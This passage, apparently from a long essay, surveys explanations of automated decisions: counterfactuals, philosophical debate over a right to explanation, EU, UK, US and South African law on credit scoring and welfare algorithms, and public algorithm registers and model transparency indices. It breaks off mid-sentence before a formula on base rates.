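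The counterfactual does help him here, because it shows which pattern the model applied, and he can argue that the pattern does not fit him. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to give some reason to think that his case is among the 5% it gets wrong. To do that, he needs to know about vegan diets, iron, anaemia and his own condition, and he needs to have received the counterfactual about his diet rather than, say, his sleep.

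The example is also weaker than it looks, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so Yaojun may be at high risk for a reason the model did not account for. Showing that a model's reason is bad does not show that its prediction is wrong. The best evidence would be the model's record with people like him. Suppose the hospital has flagged 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and that 20 of the 1,000 had thalassaemia, 12 of whom were flagged wrongly. The chance that the model was wrong about Yaojun would then be 60%, not 5%. Only the hospital could work this out, and a counterfactual would not include it.

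### Wrong data and wrong sums

The third kind covers errors in the data or the calculation. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system classifies her debt-to-income ratio as too high. A clerk may have mistyped a figure, the records may be out of date, or the formula for the ratio may be wrong.

Suppose a mortgage applicant earns £2,500 a month and pays £500 towards her debts, a ratio of 20%, but the bank has recorded the payments as £1,500, or 60%. If the refusal letter says she would have got the mortgage with a ratio below 40%, she can calculate her own ratio and see that something is wrong. It may be equally true that she would have got it with a larger deposit, but telling her so wouldn't reveal the error. Errors like these are more or less random, so the bank can't know in advance which counterfactual would expose them.

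Huang and Grote recommend that the bank simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct. This would catch the mistyped figure whatever the letter said, but it would catch a faulty formula only if the bank also showed her the ratio and the calculation behind it.

Vredenburgh discusses an Australian case in which a general description of an algorithm helped people contest faults in its calculation. The government used the algorithm to detect welfare overpayments. It took a person's income for the year and assumed that they had earned it evenly. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the thirteen fortnights when they had no income and were entitled to help. After campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal or insecure work could correct their own debt notices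 without a detailed explanation of each notice.

### Letting people question the model

Because no procedure reliably picks the right counterfactual, Huang and Grote propose that people subject to a decision choose their own. A person could submit a limited number of altered versions of her application and see the model's output for each. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a better test score, and then with a different race. The institution would have less opportunity to select explanations that suit it, and people could use facts that only they know about themselves.

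The number of queries has to be limited because someone who can query a model freely may be able to reconstruct it or infer sensitive information about other people. With ten queries, an applicant who suspected discrimination could test each of five traits on its own but only five of the ten possible pairs. If exactly one pair would have changed the decision, she would have an even chance of missing it. Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the queries over different kinds of traits.

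The bank could reduce this difficulty by running all 31 combinations itself. That would reveal nothing new to anybody, since the privacy risk comes from outsiders' queries, and an independent examiner could check that the bank had done it. The applicant could then save her queries for things not on any standard list. She would also need the model's actual output for each altered application. If the bank used a chatbot, asking it what would have changed its decision would be no substitute, because language models often get this wrong.

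A harder problem is that people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare such people to a patient with unexplained headaches. She knows more about her own life than anyone, but when the doctor asks whether anything has changed, she can't think what might be relevant. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but might never have connected it with a questionnaire about customer service. Model cards that listed the most important inputs would give people somewhere to start. Huang and Grote think the real solution may be case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, an idea they take from Vredenburgh.

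With these additions, the counterfactual is no longer cheap, because case workers cost money. Banks will also object that queries expose business secrets. People who learn how the model works can adjust their applications without becoming better borrowers, and Huang and Grote note that those who are already well off tend to be best at this. Huang and Grote present the proposal as a sketch and leave open how large a burden would be acceptable. A trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant known faults in a lending model, give people ten queries each, with or without an adviser, and count the faults each person found.

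### The case for a right to explanation

Whether institutions must bear such burdens depends on whether people have a right to an explanation. Vredenburgh argues that they have a moral right to one, whatever the law says. On her account, which follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a right limits what powerful people may do. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

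She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". It includes being able to influence the rules, plan one's behaviour around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. People need these abilities in institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically avoid. She gives the example of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. She also describes a group of teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of a secret and complicated performance model, and who could not find anybody able to explain their scores.

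Vredenburgh argues that most people need more than evidence of wrongdoing to contest a decision, even though such evidence may be easier to get than an explanation. Behm had only a tip from a friend, but she points out that his father was a lawyer. Most people in his position would not have realised that the score was grounds for a complaint. She makes the same point about employers who check applicants' credit scores. A rejected applicant may know that her score counted against her, but not that the employer treats it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. To dispute the practice, the applicant has to know why the employer thinks it is appropriate.

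The explanation Vredenburgh defends would therefore require institutions to state the main rules behind their decisions and the reasons for those rules, which is quite different from giving a feature attribution or a counterfactual. To help people plan, institutions would also tell them what generally leads to the result the institution wants, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. She thinks tailoring this information to each individual would usually cost too much, and that people should instead have free access to experts who could explain the rules and notice patterns across many cases.

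Behm's case suggests how valuable an adviser who sees more than one applicant's case could be. *Woman Sues Over Personality Test Job Rejection* (Ellin, 2012) reports that Vicky Sandy applied to a Kroger supermarket in West Virginia in 2007 and took a fifty-question test meant to predict whether she would be friendly and communicate well with customers. An adviser who had seen both her case and Behm's would have had more reason to look into the tests than either applicant had alone.

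The weakest part of Vredenburgh's argument is her optimism about complex models. She writes that computer scientists already have cheap tools for approximating a model with simple rules and for identifying the criteria behind a decision. Research on post-hoc methods gives much less reason for confidence, because the tools often disagree with each other. She does consider that some models might be describable only in vague and slightly inaccurate terms. She thinks an institution should not use such a model to distribute serious harms, or things people are entitled to, if those people can't find out how to comply with its rules.

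In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge also defend the right, but they base it on trust between companies and the people whose data they use. They argue that consent is not a single, completed transaction, especially when a company later uses the data for another purpose. Cordasco and Véliz think self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, because requiring detailed explanations would make decisions worse. They argue that where institutions do owe people such explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

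### The case against

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024), Elanor Taylor accepts that explanations would be good to have, but doubts that anyone can provide the kind people need. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. To judge whether this is fair, she has to know why loan history matters. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might matter only because rich people tend to have one. Taylor thinks the applicant is asking for the decision-maker's reasons, and that an automated system has none. *An Uninterpretable Right* similarly argues that rights to explanation in European law are reassuring but misleading.

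Vredenburgh's version of the right largely avoids this objection, because she wants the institution's reasons. A bank can explain why it lets its model use loan history, even if the model can't generate an explanation. Taylor anticipates this reply and answers that companies usually keep their reasons secret too. But a right to explanation could end that secrecy, and Taylor agrees that it would be reasonable to ask a company for its reasons if it became more open. Her doubt that anyone can identify which factors made the difference in a complex model is harder to answer. She also warns that the right would require far more openness from banks, hospitals and governments than anyone has demanded of them before.

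Taylor would judge automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a model consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, whatever is happening inside it. This approach would deal with some kinds of discrimination better than individual explanations, since a single applicant never sees the pattern. It would do little for Aisha, whose mistyped debts would hardly affect the bank's statistics. Taylor acknowledges that she has not shown how information about outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives.

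Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to get, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Aisha's mortgage supports their view, since showing her the record works better than explaining the decision. But it is difficult to know how rare the other cases are, because a mistake that only an explanation would reveal goes uncounted when nobody gives one.

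Grote was more sceptical a year before his paper with Huang. In *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025), as Huang and Grote summarise it, he and Norbert Paulo argued that laypeople lack the statistical and subject knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. They preferred a system like the one for medicines, in which independent institutions establish that a model is safe. Giving people free access to experts would partly meet the objection about knowledge, but it would cost money to provide. Huang and Grote reply to all these critics that the critics' alternatives take away people's ability to act on their own behalf. A patient who relies on a medicines regulator may still want to tell her doctor that the drug is making her ill.

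### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

Critics of the right to an explanation also complain of a double standard. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people's decisions are opaque too, and that critics of algorithms expect more transparency from them than humans can offer. A loan officer may also be biased, and may give an inaccurate, self-justifying account of why he refused somebody. Karlan and Kugelberg object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than similar areas of science and social policy receive. Taylor cites Alex London's observation that doctors often make well-supported recommendations that nobody can explain very well.

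Vredenburgh can reply that she has no double standard, since the right she defends applies to any powerful institution that people can't avoid, such as Kafka's court, whether or not it uses algorithms. She adds that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because explaining algorithms takes fewer resources. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Taylor cites, go further and argue for a higher standard for machines.

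There is a practical reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a loan officer, at least when testing for discrimination. A bank can give a model the same application 31 times in seconds, with different combinations of race, sex and age. A loan officer would notice the repetition, so nobody could expect honest answers from him. The test takes little effort and could reveal discrimination that would be almost impossible to prove against the officer. This argument does not extend to demanding a full account of the model's reasoning, which may be as hard to get from a large neural network as from a person.

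Vredenburgh herself warns against expecting too much of explanations. If a welfare office tells someone exactly why it stopped her payments but there is no appeals process, she can't use that information to get them back. An appeals process is also of little use to people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

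## What does the law require institutions to explain?

The EU has a legal right to explanation, though philosophers still disagree about a moral one. The legal right comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets people ask an organisation that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), both about credit scores, have clarified who must answer such a request and what the answer must contain.

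### When a score counts as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly described its methods, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

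That last point mattered because the GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect somebody. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score. The lender could not have explained it either, because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court had found that banks refused loans to almost everyone with an insufficient score.

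The ruling also affects whether agencies may produce such scores at all. The GDPR forbids fully automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

The 55-year-old loan applicant's bank calculates its own scores and has a loan officer sign each refusal, so her case is a little different. The Court's reasoning probably still applies, because it depends on what happens after a bad score, not on who calculated it. If the officer refuses practically everyone with a bad score, the score is the decision, even though he signs the refusal. Article 15(1)(h) may not entitle her to an explanation if he often overrules the score, because the decision is then his. Her right therefore depends on how often he does so, which only the bank knows.

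### What the explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had automatically assessed her as a bad risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more, and lost.

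D&B had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Suppose her score was the average of three ratings out of 100, and she got 90 for age, 15 for address and 90 for sex. Her score would be 65, and the statement about equal weighting would be true. But she could not learn from it that her address had pulled the score down, because the weights would be equal whatever her ratings were.

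In the real case, the explanation was probably also false. The phone company had refused CK for lack of good credit, but the information D&B sent her, including a score, showed that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK would need: the data D&B had used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that got the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check that all this was true.

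The CJEU instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, and that D&B had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. D&B could not excuse itself by saying the calculation was too complicated. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

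This standard requires an explanation to be faithful ("actually applied") and clear enough for a non-expert to follow ("intelligible"). Explanation methods often sacrifice one for the other.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

The Court ruled that an agency can't simply refuse to show a customer information by calling it a trade secret. The agency must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. The same procedure applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list. CK might therefore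 never see the evidence that would confirm D&B's explanation, but an independent authority or court could.

### Can current methods meet this standard?

A lender with a readable points system can meet it easily, since it only has to send the applicant her points and the cut-off.

A lender that uses a random forest has more trouble explaining its decisions. It could send a feature attribution, but the share given to each feature depends on the reference group the lender picks, so it is debatable whether the shares describe the procedure "actually applied". A counterfactual is safer, because the lender can run the altered application through the model and confirm that the decision changes. Counterfactuals, which the Court's hint favours, are the one kind of post-hoc explanation whose central claim is easy to check.

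The bank could still send the applicant a true counterfactual about her income and leave out her age, which is the problem Huang and Grote raise. Read as a whole, the judgment gives her some protection, because the CJEU also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the organisation used. The bank would therefore at least have to disclose that age was an input. A strict national court could also require the bank to say how much difference each input made, while a lenient one could accept the sentence about income.

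If the bank lets a chatbot decide on applications, the reasons the chatbot writes won't meet the standard, because nobody knows whether they led to the decision. The bank could instead test how the chatbot responds to altered applications, but it would have to repeat each test several times if the chatbot gives different answers to the same application. A bank that cares about compliance therefore has a good reason not to let a chatbot decide.

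### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty discussed here, in a case involving information that needs no explanation method. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when their customer reviews were too low, and closed the accounts permanently if the reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

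The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The second finding concerns Article 13 of the GDPR, which requires a company, when it collects people's data, to tell them that it makes automated decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. Uber should therefore have told drivers the rules before it suspended anyone. It could have met much of this duty with a sentence or two about what triggers a suspension and how long it lasts.

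The fine covers both breaches, so it doesn't show what the fine for a poor explanation alone would be. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and the EDPB notes that no court has yet given a final ruling.

### When an official makes the decision

The GDPR right is weakest where an official really considers each case. Two newer EU laws cover such decisions, because neither requires the decision to be fully automated.

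The first is the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. With these rights, a loan applicant doesn't need to find out how often the officer overrules the model.

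The directive now requires lenders to explain scores they buy from an agency, which the Court noted in the SCHUFA case they generally can't do. They will presumably need to get the information from the agency by contract. The word "risks" in the directive could include the risk that the score is wrong. It is too early to know whether courts will read it that way, but if they do, an applicant could ask for an error rate, which would help her decide whether to trust the score more than any list of factors would.

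The other law, the EU's AI Act, lets people ask an institution for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems used in credit scoring, hiring, education and public benefits. Critical infrastructure systems are on the list but exempt. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

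The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, under these guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk. But a developer can decide for itself that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The Act does not allow this for systems that profile people, so a credit-scoring system would remain high-risk.

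The three EU rights compare as follows:

| Right | Who owes the explanation | What it must cover | Can current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, including some credit agencies | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes for readable models, only partly for black boxes |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | As above, if the lender knows how the score arose |
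| AI Act, Article 86 | The institution using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Largely, from the institution's own records |

Article 86 is the easiest of the three to satisfy technically, because the system's role is a matter of office procedure. A bank could write that the officer saw a score of 0.62, that its policy is to refuse above 0.5 unless he finds a reason not to, and that he found none. But unless he weighed the applicant's circumstances himself, the main element of the decision is the score, and the bank must still explain how a random forest produced it.

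### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The starting date of Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers the right to an explanation, is unsettled. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The consolidated Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists exceptions. For Annex III systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions.

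On that reading, people have been able to use the right since August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) both describe the general rule that whatever the Omnibus did not postpone applies from 2 August.

A bank that wanted to refuse a request for an explanation could still argue that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that no system has that status yet. Article 6, the rule in Section 1 of Chapter III that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027. This argument seems fairly weak, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and the list already exists. The European Parliament and Council also justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and a bank doesn't need either of them to explain why it refused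 somebody.

The other argument, that the Act exempts existing systems, is better. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2027 "only if" the design changes significantly after that date. "Operators" includes institutions that use a system, and every system in use today was on the market before that date. Read literally, the exemption applies to Article 86 as well as the Act's other requirements, so a bank that never redesigned its model would never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. Public authorities could rely on the exemption only until 2 August 2030. The preamble describes this grace period mostly as relief for developers from new requirements and certification, which suggests that nobody meant it to remove an individual's right. But the article is worded more broadly than the preamble, and courts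 normally follow the article.

The uncertainty matters less for borrowers, because the Consumer Credit Directive now covers them, than for job applicants and benefit claimants. Applicants and claimants can cite Article 86 today but shouldn't count on winning. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering a separate draft law that would amend the GDPR.

### The duty to ask whether the machine is any good

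Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has let people get information about significant decisions that a machine makes alone, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI output strongly influenced the outcome.

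Huq argues that an older duty of reasonable inquiry fills part of the gap for public authorities. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to replace them. He doubted that it could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock concluded that he had not informed himself properly before deciding, and officials have had the duty of inquiry ever since.

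By analogy, a caseworker who relies heavily on a fraud score should check both the facts of the claim and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much she must find out would depend on the powers she is using and how far she relies on the score.

This idea is demanding, but courts apply it leniently. They mostly let the authority decide what to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, even if further questions would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, doubts that this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at stake. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate. The more an official relies on a system, the more central its reliability becomes to a rational decision, so the same test would require more inquiry from her.

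This duty comes closest of those in this section to requiring justified trust. Test results on similar cases might satisfy it, whereas a list of reasons beside each score would not. The duty gives the claimant no explanation, and she benefits only if the official makes the inquiries or if she can afford to go to court when the official does not. It also does not bind private banks.

### American reason notices

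US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so the European dispute over what counts as an automated decision does not arise.

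The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives an applicant to be accurate, but it doesn't require much detail. The lender must name a factor that actually affected the decision, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. The lender doesn't have to say how or why the factor counted against her. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

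It accepts several ways of picking the reasons from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These can give different answers:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Payment record | 15 | 20 | 30 |

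Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 5 on payment record, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 points short on income and 15 on payment record, so payment record is the main reason. In a system with a dozen factors, the choice of comparison group could also change which four are listed in the letter. SHAP explanations depend on their reference group in the same way. The regulation lets the lender choose the comparison group.

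In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a lender may not use a complex model if it can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, however good the model's predictions. The Bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy a lender must be able to validate, which may be impossible with some models. A second circular, in 2023, added that ticking the nearest box on a sample form is not enough. But circulars only interpret the law, and the Bureau can easily withdraw them. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on either circular needs to check its current status. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it is in the Act and the regulation.

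Criminal defendants have less protection than borrowers. A Wisconsin judge saw Eric Loomis's COMPAS risk score before sending him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because COMPAS's maker kept its method secret and he could not challenge the score's accuracy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, allowing judges to consider such scores as long as the score does not determine the sentence and the judge has independent reasons for it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

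The Wisconsin court did require written warnings for judges who receive a score. The warnings must state, among other things, that the maker does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies have raised questions about how the tool treats minority offenders. Such a warning is arguably more useful to a judge than an explanation of the score, since it concerns reliability. But without figures, the judge can't tell how much to discount the score. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* went further than *Loomis*, where the maker kept its secret, by requiring an EU company to show the secret to a court.

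### A reason that nobody could answer

South Africa's relief-grant case concerns what people can do after they receive an explanation. The government pays a small monthly grant to adults with almost no income, and it decided who qualified by automatically checking government databases and bank accounts. Deposits could count as income even if they were loans or gifts from relatives. A refused applicant might learn that the system had found another source of income. She could appeal, but she could not submit new evidence, so she could not show where the money had come from.

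In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (January 2025), the High Court in Pretoria found several parts of this scheme unlawful, including the reliance on those checks and the bar on new evidence. The government then sought leave to appeal. The applicants needed somebody with the power to look at a bank statement and change the result. Opacity was not their problem, since "you received 700 rand in March" is a clear and faithful explanation.

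### Do lawful explanations inform anyone?

Górski's complaint about explainable AI is fundamentally about what the law accepts. A bank can send a refused applicant a list of percentages and plausibly claim to have described the logic involved, although she can check and dispute almost none of it.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law. They found that each area calls for explanations with different properties and that current methods don't fully meet any of these needs. The methods fell short mainly in correctness and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. A company can therefore produce an explanation that appears to comply with the law without knowing whether it is accurate.

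The best reply to the critics is that they are describing bad compliance rather than the law. According to the CJEU, the purpose of the right is to enable people to contest decisions, and an explanation that no ordinary person can use does not serve that purpose. The Austrian court rejected D&B's statement about equal weighting, which was the kind of technically phrased, uninformative answer the critics have in mind.

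An enforceable duty to explain also does some good even when the recipient learns little, because the company has to commit to an account of what it did, and an authority with access to the system can check that account against the system. The reasoned justification that Górski prefers is harder to check, because it can be true whatever the model did. The law should probably require both the account and the justification, and Article 86, which refers to the "main elements of the decision", may turn out to be a step towards that.

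But that reply holds only if somebody checks the explanation. An authority usually looks at one only after a complaint, and people have little reason to complain about an explanation that sounds right. CK knew something was wrong because D&B had told her that her credit was very good. If its letter had given a plausible but equally false reason for the refusal, she would probably have accepted it. Even with such an obvious contradiction, she needed unusual persistence to pursue a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but judges were still working out what explanation D&B owed her in February 2025.

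## What can a non-expert learn from published statements about a system?

Anybody can read a transparency statement without asking for it, whereas CK had to fight for years to learn about one score. A loan applicant may learn from such a statement how often the system is wrong, but not why the bank refused her.

### What institutions publish

AI developers publish model cards, which typically give a model's purpose, limits and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019. For their most capable models, companies often publish longer system cards, which also cover safeguards and tests for dangerous behaviour. The companies write these documents themselves and largely choose what to include.

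Governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 there were 69 active ones worldwide (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, 2026). In *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, complained about slow progress when the national register held 1,000 algorithms. It wants registration to be compulsory for public bodies.

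Since 2024, UK central government departments have had to register their algorithmic tools using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares this template with its Chinese counterpart. Tier 1 of the UK template is a brief overview for the general public, and Tier 2 covers how the tool works and what effects it has. Both tiers are online and searchable. By early 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

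The shortest kind of statement is a notice that the institution used AI, such as a line in a letter. Notices matter because a benefit claimant who doesn't know that an algorithm picked out her file has no reason to look for it in a register. In 2024 the Dutch authority advised that people should be able to find out if automated risk selection, in which a program chooses the files that staff will examine, came before a decision about them. But according to *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), sent to parliament by the Dutch interior ministry, public agencies told researchers in 2025 that their decisions do not mention risk selection. Some agencies were working on this, and others may not have realised that their tools counted as risk selection. The study was small, and the ministry warns against generalising from it.

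### One register entry

In 2022 two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, published a UK register entry for DARAT, a tool meant to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. Suppose a woman has reported her partner and an officer has graded her case as low risk. She wants to know whether the tool had anything to do with it. Going by Pi and colleagues' analysis, this is what she could learn from the entry:

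| Her question | Does the entry answer it? |
|---|---|
| What is the tool for? | Yes |
| What information does it use? | Yes, with detailed data sources and 46 risk factors |
| What harm might it do, and to whom? | No. The police wrote that they would provide an impact assessment before deployment |
| Do the police use it now? | No. The entry still describes a tool awaiting deployment |
| How often has it been wrong in real cases? | No. The police published the entry before any real use |
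| Did it affect the grading of my case? | No. The entry is about the tool, not about cases |

The entry is unusually detailed about how the police built the tool, but it would not help her much and could even mislead her. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the police had neither added the impact assessment nor updated the entry, although the project was on hold. The researchers knew about the hold only from other sources. A woman who found the entry in 2025 might reasonably have concluded that the tool was in use or soon would be.

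Leaving the entry unchanged was legal. UK organisations decide which changes are big enough to report, they have no deadline for reporting them, and nobody outside checks what they write. A House of Lords committee suggested in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

China does nearly the opposite. A company must register a public-facing AI service there before it can legally launch it, and must give the regulator a security self-assessment. For large models, it must also submit test sets and lists of blocked keywords. The public sees little more than the company and product names, the purpose and a registration number. A Chinese user therefore knows that a regulator has allowed the service to launch, which a British reader never knows about a registered tool. But Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully check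 such detailed submissions, and a review that requires lists of blocked keywords is not mainly a check on whether the system treats a particular user correctly.

### How much the statements leave out

A system that is missing from a register may still exist. Peljto and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. When Esther Nieuwenhuizen studied Dutch municipalities, more than half had registered nothing. UK government departments have done better. By the end of 2025, they had published records for every tool within the rules that they had identified by that March, though this did not include the public bodies attached to them.

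The entries often contain little information. Only 5% of those in the Dutch register included an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Peljto and colleagues also audited two German platforms that publish information about AI systems, using a checklist from a 2025 proposal for a national register. They found gaps on several points, especially training data and risk assessments. The operators were not trying to meet that checklist, so the audit mainly shows how far Germany is from having a proper register.

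Companies differ even more in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It used 100 indicators, each a piece of information a developer could disclose. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

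The average had been 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added several companies, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but not in 2025.

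A high score doesn't mean that a model is good, because developers earn credit for disclosing information whether or not it is reassuring. They can earn credit for disclosing how much water they used during training as well as for disclosing a test of the model's risks. Somebody deciding whether to rely on a model needs the test results most, and most developers publish some. But Wan and colleagues found that developers often explain too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests.

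They also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Overlap makes a high score less meaningful, just as 90% on an exam is not impressive if the student had already seen half of the questions. A reader who doesn't know about the overlap will overestimate the system.

Even if a model's developer disclosed everything it knew, a loan applicant would learn little about how well the model works at her bank. The developer tests the model on general tasks, but the bank uses it on loan applications, with its own instructions. Only the bank can find out how often the model gets an application wrong under those instructions.

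### A true figure that misleads

Suppose a benefits office publishes test results in its register entry: "Our system detects 95% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags only 5% of honest ones." Both figures are correct. A caseworker who has read this and opens a flagged claim will probably think the claimant is almost certainly committing fraud.

Whether she is right depends on how common fraud is. Say the office receives 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent. The system flags 95 of the fraudulent claims and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest ones. Of the 590 flagged claims, 95 (16%) are fraudulent and the rest are honest.

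In general, if *s* is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, and *p* the share of all claims that are fraudulent, then the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent is

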